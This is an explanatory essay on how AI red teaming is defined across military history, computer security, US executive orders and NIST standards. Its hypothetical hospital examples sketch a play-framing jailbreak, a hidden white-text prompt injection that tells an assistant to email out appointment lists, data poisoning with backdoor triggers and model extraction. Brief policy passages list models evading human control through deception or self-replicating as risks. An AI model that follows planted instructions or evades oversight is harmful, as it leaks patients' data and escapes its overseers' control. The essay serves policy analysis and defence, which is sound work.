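# What AI Red Teaming Means in Law, Standards and Practice

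## Red teaming before generative AI

AI red teaming means probing an artificial intelligence (AI) system to find out how it fails. Testers may try to get a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon, make an image classifier misread a photograph, or copy a model that its owner keeps private. AI companies advertise the practice when they release new products, specialist firms sell it as a service, and governments have written it into orders and guidance. But there is no settled definition of red teaming. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, called the definition "fuzzy" and noted that organisations do not even agree on the spelling. AI developers took the name from computer security, which had taken it from the US military, and the older meanings still shape what people expect of a red team.

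### Military red teams

War games used red and blue for opposing sides before the term "red team" existed. The Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game called Kriegsspiel in 1812. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), its blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and its red pieces for the enemy. The American term dates from the Cold War, when red also meant the Soviet Red Army. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, the transcript of a book launch, the author Micah Zenko says the earliest public use he found was in 1963, when a columnist described a strange game in the Pentagon about the purchase of a bomber. In the game, a red team started from an end result and worked backwards to how it had come about. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called the team his devil's advocates.

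Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, described how teams of this kind worked in games that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US Air Force. One game, played over two afternoons, imagined a crisis in northern Europe in 1966. Five players on the BLUE team represented the United States and Norway, and five on the RED team represented the Soviet Union. A CONTROL team represented every other country and acted as referee. CONTROL first described how the crisis began. RED and BLUE then went to separate rooms for about an hour to draw up plans, came back and disclosed them to each other, and CONTROL decided what would have happened. The teams then withdrew again to respond to the new situation.

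Averch and Lavin thought games were better than written scenarios in one respect, because a scenario writer invents both sides' moves and so cannot be surprised. They claimed few other advantages. The players knew less than real officials, and the teams had too little time to agree on a single plan. Averch and Lavin also wrote that such games predict poorly.

Members of the RED team made decisions for an opponent but did not break into anything. Other red teams look for faults in their own side's thinking instead of playing an opponent. Longbine (2008), in *Red Teaming*, defined the practice as a function carried out by trained people that gives commanders an independent means of exploring alternatives in plans, operations, concepts, organisations and capabilities. According to *Maximize Your Returns*, an article from the US Army War College, the Army needs such people down to battalion level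 because units keep producing inadequate plans. Zenko's best-known example comes from the Central Intelligence Agency. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its director, George Tenet, asked for a "Red Cell" of six or seven people to write about terrorism. None of them was an expert on the subject. Tenet wanted analysis so unlike the agency's usual product that it would annoy senior officials. Gillespie and colleagues, drawing on Zenko's book, trace the idea to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic Church appointed a Devil's Advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood.

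By the mid-1960s, red teaming included both questioning assumptions and playing the enemy, and neither use has the better claim to the name. Majumdar and colleagues hold that questioning assumptions was the original purpose, and they fault AI companies for testing only what they have already built. McNamara's devil's advocates fit this account, but the RED players of 1964 and the red pieces of 1812 stood for an enemy. By Majumdar and colleagues' own chronology, the US Army set up its school for this kind of critical analysis, at Fort Leavenworth, only after the intelligence failures in Iraq.

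### Red teams in computer security

Majumdar and colleagues date red teaming's move into computing to the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an outsider would. In the 1990s, groups that did much the same work were called "tiger teams". WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) describes a modern red team as a group of authorised hackers who enter a company's network, move from system to system and leave without anyone noticing. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team in similar terms.

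Companies buy several other checks that outsiders easily confuse with red teaming. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its patient records are secure. The cheapest check is a vulnerability scan, in which software lists the hospital's servers that run programs with known flaws. The list is useful, but it does not show how far an intruder could get by exploiting those flaws.

In a penetration test, the hospital hires people to attack a defined target, such as the website where patients book appointments. The staff who run the site usually know the test is coming. The testers look for weaknesses in that one system, prove that an attacker could use them, and report their findings.

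A cyber red-team exercise starts with an adversary and a goal. A hospital, for example, might ask the team to act like a criminal gang that wants to copy patient records and demand a ransom. The two sides first agree rules of engagement, which put some systems, such as the ventilators, off limits. The team then chooses how to get in. It may send a receptionist a false email, find a password on her computer and try it on other machines until it reaches the records. Meanwhile, the hospital's security staff believe any alarm is real. Zenko describes one professional intruder who walks into offices in a shirt that reads "your company's IT guy" and carries a forged letter from the head of security. At the end, the hospital learns which flaws exist, how the team combined them and whether anybody noticed.

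*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction. A red team models an adversary and surveys weaknesses from the adversary's point of view, while penetration testers look for vulnerabilities in a given computer system. The paper also cites Wood and Duggan's warning that red teaming "is not an audit". An auditor would compare the hospital's conduct with a written standard, which might require it to close the accounts of staff who leave. Wood and Duggan feared that people who mistake a red team for auditors will share less about possible weaknesses. That seems right, since employees who expect a grade have a reason to hide the weaknesses that the red team most needs to hear about. Zenko similarly says that an organisation should not dismiss the guard who let the intruder walk past.

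Red teaming does not itself fix the weaknesses it finds. Zenko says that hired intruders always get in, that they find the same weak passwords and unsegmented networks year after year, and that executives often read the report and put it aside. In the 1990s, a red team at the US Federal Aviation Administration repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners, but by his account the agency did little with the findings.

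### Attacks on machine learning

*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, dates the idea of an "AI red team" to several years before generative AI, the systems that produce text and images on request. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) already recommended red-team exercises for machine learning. It cited two early efforts, an open library of benchmarks and models called CleverHans and a 2017 attack-and-defence contest at a major research conference. Attacks in those years mostly targeted systems that sort or label things, and they exploited the way such systems learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules.

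Suppose the hospital uses a model to flag possible tumours on chest X-rays. An attacker could alter a few pixels in an X-ray showing a tumour so slightly that a radiologist sees no difference, yet the model classifies it as healthy. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The attacker could instead add mislabelled scans to the model's training data, which is called data poisoning. One version of this plants a backdoor, so that the model works normally unless an image contains a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner.

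The attacker might also want the model itself. A thief who breaks into the hospital's server can copy the weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training. An attacker without that access can send in thousands of scans, record the answers and train a copy on them, which is called model extraction. Another attack, membership inference, shows whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data, which may be enough to reveal that the patient was ill.

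These attacks differ from ordinary hacking partly because the owner often cannot fix the flaw. Programmers can close many software holes with a small change to the code, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have made little progress against adversarial examples after more than a decade of study. Computer security has some flaws of this kind too, such as Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors. The industry responds to Spectre by blocking known exploits and trying to make others harder to carry out.

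The people who studied attacks on models were largely not the people who ran cyber red teams. Sinha and colleagues charted the stages of work reported in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. Every AI paper mentioned an attack on an AI component, but no cyber paper did. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms beforehand, scanning, or analysing the surrounding software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, particularly in a trade that publishes little, but that alone is unlikely to explain so complete a split.

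### Attacks in ordinary language

Crafting an adversarial example or poisoning a data set took technical skill, and often access to the model or its data. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and reply in text, removed much of that barrier. Users control these models with prompts, the words they type in, and attackers can do the same. Gillespie and colleagues report that over 2,000 volunteers tried to get harmful output from leading models at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, and that the organisers had opened the event to novices, even children with no programming knowledge.

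Developers try to prevent such output with guardrails, which are training, instructions or filters that make a model refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its guardrails should have stopped. Suppose the hospital now runs a chatbot for patients that refuses to write a sick note in a doctor's name. Using only ordinary English, a user might ask for a scene from a play in which a doctor dictates one. If the chatbot then writes the note, the jailbreak has worked.

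In a prompt injection, the hostile instructions are in material the model processes, rather than in the user's request. The hospital has a second assistant that summarises referral letters for its clerks. Someone sends a letter with an instruction, in white type on a white page, to email the day's appointment list to an outside address. When a clerk asks for a summary, the model may follow that instruction because it receives the clerk's request and the letter as one stretch of text.

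Red teaming these systems soon came to mean, usually, typing prompts and adapting to the replies. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes a typical exercise in four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the model, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to improve the model. Testers mostly carry out the third step by prompting, either by hand or with a program. After the DEF CON event, CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* objected that such prompting is closer to stress-testing software than to cyber red teaming, and that it leaves out every AI system that does not take instructions in words.

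AI red teaming also often leaves out the adversary. Security teams work from a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, how, with what resources and why. For the hospital's records, that could be a criminal gang with stolen passwords and a month to spend, or a bored employee with a valid login, and the two call for different tests. Feffer and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, to mean the risk or risks that an evaluation covers. That fits the six published cases they examined, where broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because the model produced it easily, whereas a specific adversary would have given them a reason to try something harder.

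### Safety and security

CSET's distinction between safety and security helps to explain why the adversary dropped out of red teaming. CSET defines AI safety as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction, and AI security as defending systems against malicious actors. If the hospital's chatbot tells a parent to give a small child an adult dose of a painkiller, that is a safety failure, even though no attacker is involved. The theft of the model's weights is a security failure, even if all the model's answers are medically sound. Jailbreaks involve both, since someone defeats a defence and the output may then hurt a third person. CSET complained that prompting focuses red teaming too much on safety and neglects theft, poisoning and other security threats.

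Sinha and colleagues want to end the split by treating AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming. They argue mainly that attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. They acknowledge an opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own disclosure centres and reward schemes for people who report flaws. Their case is strong for the X-ray model, because an intruder who can log in to the server and change the results has no need to alter images. It is weaker for the painkiller. No intruder would ask that question, so an exercise built on imitating intruders would probably miss the model's answer. Sinha and colleagues propose to bring in outside specialists, such as psychologists or virologists, when an exercise covers harms to people or society. That is sensible, but it takes the work well beyond imitating an attacker,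 which they call the defining feature of red teaming.

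## The definition in Executive Order 14110 and what replaced it

On 30 October 2023, less than three months after the DEF CON event, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), an order on AI that defined "AI red-teaming". An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind companies only through powers that Congress has given the president. A later president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 within fifteen months.

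### What the definition requires

The definition, in section 3(d), has two sentences. The first gives the meaning of the term, and the second describes how people usually do red teaming. Much of the wording is qualified.

| Element | Qualifier | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| A "structured testing effort" | none | Yes |
| The aim of finding "flaws and vulnerabilities" | none | Yes |
| An AI system as the target | none | Yes |
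| A "controlled environment" | "often" | No |
| Collaboration with AI developers | "often" | No |
| Dedicated "red teams" | "most often" | No |
| "Adversarial methods" | "most often" | No |
| Harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, risks of misuse | "such as" | No, these are examples |

The order did not define "structured", "flaw" or "vulnerability". "Structured" presumably excludes a patient who casually tries a jailbreak on the hospital's chatbot. It would not exclude researchers who follow a plan to test the chatbot without asking its developer, because under the definition red teaming is only "often" done in collaboration with developers. The target can be any AI system, which Section 3(e) defines as any software, hardware, tool or other listed item that runs "in whole or in part using AI". This includes the hospital's X-ray model as well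 as its chatbot.

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists write 200 routine questions about doses, put each one to the chatbot and check the replies against the correct answers. Nobody plays an attacker or tries to trick the model, and most hospitals would call this quality control. On the order's wording alone, it is also AI red-teaming, because the pharmacists are following a plan to find errors in an AI system. A wrong dose is also a harmful output, which is one of the order's own examples.

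The definition covers tests that involve no attacker. Security people use "vulnerabilities" to imply somebody who might exploit them, but the definition pairs the word with "flaws" and lists "limitations" among the things a red team finds, and a limitation needs no attacker. Other sections of the order are better evidence that the drafters probably meant something narrower. Section 4.1 gave NIST one task on evaluating and auditing AI capabilities and a separate one on red teaming, and section 10.1 mentions external testing "including AI red-teaming for generative AI". These distinctions would be largely pointless if every structured test were red teaming. However, the definition doesn't include this narrower meaning, so a company that wanted to call a dose check red teaming could have quoted section 3(d) in its defence.

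The requirement to look for flaws excludes some tests, such as timing the chatbot's replies only to decide how many servers the hospital should rent. Many ordinary accuracy tests would still meet the requirement, since a tester who counts correct answers usually wants to know about the wrong ones too.

### What the order attached to the term

Section 4.2 gave the definition practical effect through a reporting requirement. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the requirement on companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These companies had to tell the government their training plans, who held the models' weights and how they protected them, and how the models performed in red-team tests. They also had to describe what they had done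 to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the test results.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many settings. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had tried to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

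Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The term "red teaming" therefore covered much more than the testing that had to be reported. For example, it would have covered the work of the hospital's pharmacists, even though the hospital had no duty to report it.

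The clause also required companies to report tests but did not require them to run any. Reports were due to begin after 90 days, while NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red teaming. Until the guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any relevant testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had conducted none had no results to give. After that, they would report how their models performed in tests based on the guidance. This assumed that companies would test, and the clause specified no consequence if they did not. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* reported that certain developers would have to submit their results for government review before releasing a model, but the clause referred to reporting "on an ongoing basis" and gave no agency the power to stop a model's release.

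For the interim period the order listed the subjects that reports had to cover:

- whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

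This list fits the definition poorly. A model that finds a hole in a bank's software and writes a working exploit is doing a difficult task well, so it has no flaw in the usual sense. The danger is in who might ask it to do this. The list also omits discriminatory output, one of the definition's leading examples. The government had defined red teaming as a search for faults, but it first asked to hear mostly about dangerous abilities.

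NIST had to establish guidelines, including procedures and processes, to enable developers to conduct "AI red-teaming tests". It also had to help provide testing environments. The task excluded AI used as a component of national security systems. NIST's guidance was important because the definition left open almost every question about how to run a test.

### Objections to the definition

Security specialists immediately noticed that the term's meaning had broadened. The day after the signing, Axios wrote that red teaming in AI had taken on an "expanded definition", which covered any program that let users find out which prompts produce bad outputs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* compared the text with NIST's existing security definition and concluded that the order used red teaming as an umbrella term for potentially many kinds of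 test, which did not have to involve an adversarial attack or concern security.

The order's definition arguably covered penetration tests, automated scans and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), although these find different things by different methods. The Center's practical worry was that a company could run only the cheapest of them and truthfully say that it had done red teaming.

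Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, were more concerned with what the policy left open: who sets the targets, who sits on the team and who decides whether an attack has succeeded. In their example of a healthcare chatbot, engineers from a competing company would probably find different weaknesses than an academic lab would, and advocates for underserved patients would look for different things again. Yet each group could report that it had red-teamed the chatbot. Success can also be hard to judge. Anyone can see that a model has revealed a social security number, but it takes an expert to establish whether a recipe for a biological weapon would work, and people disagree about how toxic a remark is. Testers also need to agree on how long to keep trying before they call an attack a failure.

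Section 3(d) does not settle any of these questions or require a threat model. Fazelpour and colleagues feared that such a loose practice would let companies certify their own products and control how they themselves are held to account.

Other critics thought the order relied too heavily on red teaming, however it was defined. Brian J. Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, told Axios that the rise of red teaming had pushed aside other ways of holding developers to account, such as algorithmic impact assessments, which examine a system's likely effects on people. His colleague Ranjit Singh said that nobody had yet settled what models should be allowed to share. If the hospital's chatbot explains how much of a painkiller is fatal, it may help a worried parent or endanger a suicidal patient, so the hospital has to decide which answer it wants before testers can record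 a failure. David Brumley, a computer security professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted companies and policymakers to examine the algorithms and data behind the models instead of the models' outputs.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also pointed out that the order barely considered independent researchers. US law protects some people who look for security holes in good faith, including through an exemption from a copyright rule against breaking digital locks. It was unclear whether this protection extended to someone who coaxed a chatbot into a racist reply, because that is not strictly a security test. People whom the order defined as red teamers might therefore still have faced legal action for their work.

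### The case for a broad definition

The Center nevertheless welcomed the attention to harms outside security, and rightly, because testers who only imitate intruders would miss the painkiller error. CSET, whose article on the DEF CON contest does not discuss the order, also wanted a definition that covered both safety and security. It warned that a testing requirement would be wide open to interpretation if regulators confused red teaming with AI testing in general. It sees red teaming as one phase in a longer process of finding vulnerabilities and failures.

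Fazelpour and colleagues wanted more detail, but they also accepted that strict instructions can stop a team from looking beyond the risks everyone already expects. A fixed list of attacks written in October 2023 would soon have gone out of date, and the drafters could reasonably leave methods to NIST.

These arguments support a broad view of what counts as a failure, but not an equally broad view of what counts as red teaming. The order could have covered wrong doses, discrimination and stolen weights while requiring testers to search actively for failures, adapt to what they found and state whose behaviour they were imitating. The pharmacists could meet that standard by posing as confused or impatient parents and following up the chatbot's weaker answers. Section 3(d) accepted their fixed list of questions instead. This breadth in method is more damaging than breadth in the failures covered,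 because a company could satisfy the definition without trying hard to break its own model.

### Revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives that order's title as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The definition and the instruction to the Commerce Department to collect red-team results both lost their force.

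Agencies had already acted on many of Biden's instructions, and cancelling the order did not by itself undo their work. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the old order, including NIST's guidance on red teaming. The new order also called for an AI action plan.

The result was the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying mainly to government, not the private sector. Such a plan assigns work to agencies, so it could not replace a duty that companies had under the Defense Production Act.

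On 11 December 2025, Trump signed *Executive Order No. 14365* (2025) to establish a national policy framework for AI. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the order created a process for identifying state AI policies that the administration might challenge, and linked that review to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The order was mainly about whether the federal government or the states may regulate AI. It matters to red teaming because, with the federal reporting duty gone, state laws were one of the few remaining ways to create a testing duty in the United States.

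### The 2026 order and its unpublished framework

Trump addressed the testing of powerful models again on 2 June 2026, in *Executive Order 14409*. The order calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, but it does not define red teaming or use the term. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

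The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a company ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The company and the government then choose together which partners get early access. A separate clause bars interpreting any of this as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance.

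Benchmarking, which can overlap with red teaming, gives every model the same tasks, such as breaking into a set of practice servers, and compares the scores. A red team instead chooses each step based on what the last one revealed, so it may find a failure that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. The 2026 order calls for testing how good a model is at hacking, one of the four subjects on Biden's interim list, but not whether a chatbot discriminates or gives dangerous medical advice. The Congressional Research Service describes this as part of an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security.

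The Research Service thinks the review could help detect weaknesses earlier, but it warns of gaps if big developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short. It adds that participating companies may face closer questions about their "red-teaming results". The order does not mention such results, so the Research Service is assuming that developers already have some.

Officials finished the framework by the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments of what frontier models could do in an attack. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it excludes open models, whose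 weights anyone can download.

Nobody outside the process can check whether the framework defines or mentions red teaming. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials showed industry representatives the final text at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it. The text contained no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release.

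CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* also reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose whether a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders can't judge that without the standards or the findings.

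On 9 September, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to release the text. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described doubts about which models it covers and who has access to it. There may be good reasons to keep the questions in hacking tests secret, since a developer who saw them in advance could train a model to do well, or badly, on them. But this does not explain why the government should withhold the definition of a covered model or a description of the kind of testing it does.

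### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that on the same day he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term in documents other than statutes, as far as the law permits. An executive order reviving the 2023 definition under that rule would probably need a new name for "AI red-teaming".

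The accord sets out four layers of control, none of which is red teaming. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure that models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. The accord covers a wider range of dangers than the June order, but not the discriminatory outputs included in Biden's definition.

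An outside evaluator could use a red team to test whether the controls hold. It could also read the company's procedures, interview a few engineers and confirm that everyone follows the rules, which is closer to the audit that Wood and Duggan distinguished from red teaming. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord does not name the auditors or set detailed technical standards for what they must test. The accord also creates no legal requirement or penalty, although Trump called it "morally binding".

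The companies have since agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a report of a meeting on 3 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. A company could therefore meet both deadlines but hire its auditor a month before finishing those standards.

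## How NIST and other standards bodies use the term

Order 14110 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on AI red-teaming. NIST's existing definition of a red team, which came from computer security, required an attacker, but the definition of AI red-teaming it published in July 2024 did not. NIST kept both definitions, so the term's meaning depends on which NIST document it appears in. Most of these documents do not bind private companies, but many companies follow them, and some laws adopt NIST's meaning.

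### Red teams in the security documents

NIST's cybersecurity glossary defines a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation's security. NIST took the entry from the 2022 edition of CNSSI 4009, the US government's glossary for national security systems. The team's purpose is to improve the organisation's defences by showing what damage a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team. In the related entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the blue team protects the organisation over a significant period, in realistic working conditions and under set rules.

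The mock theft of the hospital's patient records is a red-team exercise under the glossary's definition. The definition hardly fits if the same people type jailbreaks into a copy of the chatbot, because nobody is defending anything and the hospital learns little about its overall security.

NIST turned the idea into a recommended practice in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy safeguards, or "controls". The current fifth revision dates from 2020. Under control CA-8(2), *Red Team Exercises*, an organisation simulates adversaries' attempts to compromise its systems, following rules of engagement. The control has a blank for the organisation to specify the exercises, so they can be demanding or modest.

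NIST describes red team exercises as an extension of penetration testing, because they also show how well the organisation defends itself. Its notes on the control, which ATO Pathways reproduces, allow the team to attack hardware, software and business processes, deceive staff by email or telephone, or read a screen over someone's shoulder.

None of this excludes AI. The hospital's red team could send the referral letter with hidden instructions and see whether the assistant emails out the appointment list. But the team would be treating the assistant as a way to attack the hospital, so it would have no reason to check the chatbot's advice on painkillers.

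### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's main definition of AI red-teaming is in AI 600-1, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which it published in final form in July 2024. The Generative AI Profile, as it is usually called, adapts a general framework from January 2023 to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks, including false statements made with confidence, harmful bias and help with making weapons, and suggests actions to manage them.

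In an appendix, NIST defines AI red-teaming as a structured exercise that tests an AI system for "flaws and vulnerabilities such as inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". The exercise often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the system's developers.

NIST took most of this wording from Biden's order but left out the optional part about dedicated red teams and adversarial methods, which had shown what the drafters had in mind. It also added "inaccurate" as the first example. As a result, the hospital pharmacists' dose questions fit NIST's definition even more easily than the order's.

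A page later, the appendix describes red teaming again, this time as an exercise to identify harmful behaviour, work out how it could occur and stress-test the system's safeguards. The sentence ends with an unmatched quotation mark, so NIST may have taken it from another text. This version requires more than the first, because stress-testing safeguards means trying to get past the chatbot's refusals, which the pharmacists never do. A company that wanted to do the minimum would presumably quote the first version.

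In the Profile, NIST classifies red teaming as "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups, surveys and field tests of how people use a system. SP 800-53 had grouped red teaming with penetration testing. NIST tells organisations that collect feedback to follow the rules for research on human subjects, including informed consent and payment, so the Profile treats red teamers as people the organisation must protect. In a cyber exercise, the red teamers are hired professionals, and the people who have not consented are the staff being tested, such as the hospital receptionists who receive the fake emails.

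The Profile describes four types of AI red teaming, according to who does it:

- Members of the public test a system they might use, and they bring their own experience to the task. NIST thinks this works better with large groups.
- Experts test within their field, such as medicine or cybersecurity.
- Experts and the public work together when specialists are hard to recruit. The experts might check or rewrite prompts that the public has written.
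- People work with a generative AI system, which can cost less than using people alone and may bring out different harms.

These testers don't have to imitate anyone, whereas a cyber red teamer is useful for imitating an attacker. A patient in the first group, for example, is useful because she tries the hospital's chatbot as herself. Both kinds of tester can find serious faults, but a report that a system has "passed red teaming" would mean very different things depending on which kind tested it.

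The Profile also suggests red teaming to assess how well a system withstands prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction, all of which require an attacker. An organisation that follows this advice will do something close to security work, though the definition of red teaming doesn't require it to.

NIST also cautions that the quality of red-teaming results depends on the team's background and expertise, and says that organisations should analyse the results further before using them in decisions. In a separate passage on testing before release, it warns that "jailbreaking or prompt engineering tests" may not systematically assess whether a system is valid or reliable. It does not say whether these tests count as red teaming.

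### Misuse, secure software and ARIA

NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 26 July 2024, the order's deadline for guidelines on red-teaming tests. It announced the draft as part of its work on guidelines for evaluation and red teaming. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) dates the second version to 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, and welcomes its fuller guidance for companies across the AI supply chain.

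AI 800-1 deals with misuse, so its red teaming again involves an adversary. He acts much like a customer, asking a model for help with a weapon or a cyberattack rather than breaking into anything, and the red team's job is to find out how much help he would get. CITP, an information technology policy centre at Princeton University, asked NIST to supplement the red teaming of models with attention to "downstream attack surfaces", meaning weaknesses in whatever people build with a model. A team that tested only the model would miss such a weakness in the hospital's letter assistant, where the hidden instruction does serious damage only because the hospital has connected the model to its email.

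Two other NIST documents deal with security. SP 800-218A, finalized in July 2024, extends NIST's advice on secure software development to AI. It mentions red teaming, penetration testing and adversarial testing among the ways to test a model. In March 2025, NIST released a new edition of AI 100-2, its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and it covers the hospital's X-ray model as well as its chatbot. A red team could use it to write a threat model, but it doesn't explain how to run an exercise.

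NIST uses the term more narrowly in its evaluation programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), than in the Profile. ARIA has three parts, and only one of them is called red teaming. Model testing checks whether a system can do what its developer claims. Red teaming tests the system's safeguards by having people try to make it fail. Field testing looks at what happens when people use the system in the ordinary way. The pharmacists' fixed list of questions would belong under model testing, and a patient asking about her own prescription would be part of a field test.

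The ARIA pilot put this into practice in September and October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone over eighteen who lived in the United States could enrol, and that 457 people did. They tried to get three language models to produce as many rule-breaking outputs as possible. The three tasks were to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

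The spoiler task makes sense as a test of method because the rule is clear and a tester can easily see when the system has broken it, even though criminals would have little reason to extract the ending of a film. ARIA's red teaming is adversarial in that testers work against the system's safeguards, but they do not have to imitate a particular adversary. This is a reasonable middle position between the glossary and the Profile, and NIST would have avoided some confusion by writing it into the Profile's definition.

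| Document and status | Object tested | Adversary required? | Who tests | Safety or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity glossary, 2022 wording | An organisation's defences | Yes | An authorised group | Security |
| SP 800-53, control CA-8(2), final, 2020 | An organisation's systems, staff and processes | Yes | Chosen by the organisation, ideally skilled penetration testers | Security and privacy |
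| Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, final, 2024 | A generative AI model or system | No | The public, experts, both, or people with AI | Both |
| SP 800-218A, final, 2024 | AI models and the software around them | No | Left to the developer | Security |
| AI 100-2, final, 2025 edition | Machine-learning models of all kinds | Yes, in the attacks it classifies | Not specified | Mainly security |
| AI 800-1, second public draft, 2025 | Powerful general-purpose models | Yes, someone who misuses the model | Teams inside or outside the developer | Both |
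| ARIA, pilot, 2024 | Applications built on language models | No, but testers work against the safeguards | Members of the public | Mainly safety |

The glossary and the Profile define the term, and the SP 800-53 control specifies an exercise. In AI 800-1, NIST mostly uses red teaming as a tool for another purpose.

### What commenters asked for in 2024

In December 2023, before it settled on the Profile's wording, NIST asked the public for information to help it carry out the order, and red teaming was one of the topics (NIST 2023). NIST's list of comments has more than 240 entries, most dated 2 February 2024. The commenters include the main AI developers, hospitals and a nurses' union.

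In its comments on AI testing and red teaming, the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group concerned with finding and reporting security flaws, wanted NIST to treat security and non-security testing separately (Mitchell, 2024, *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*). The council was not asking NIST to drop non-security testing, because it saw testing as a protection against discrimination and inaccuracy as well as poor security. It also insisted that testing should be only one part of a programme that included risk assessment and incident response plans.

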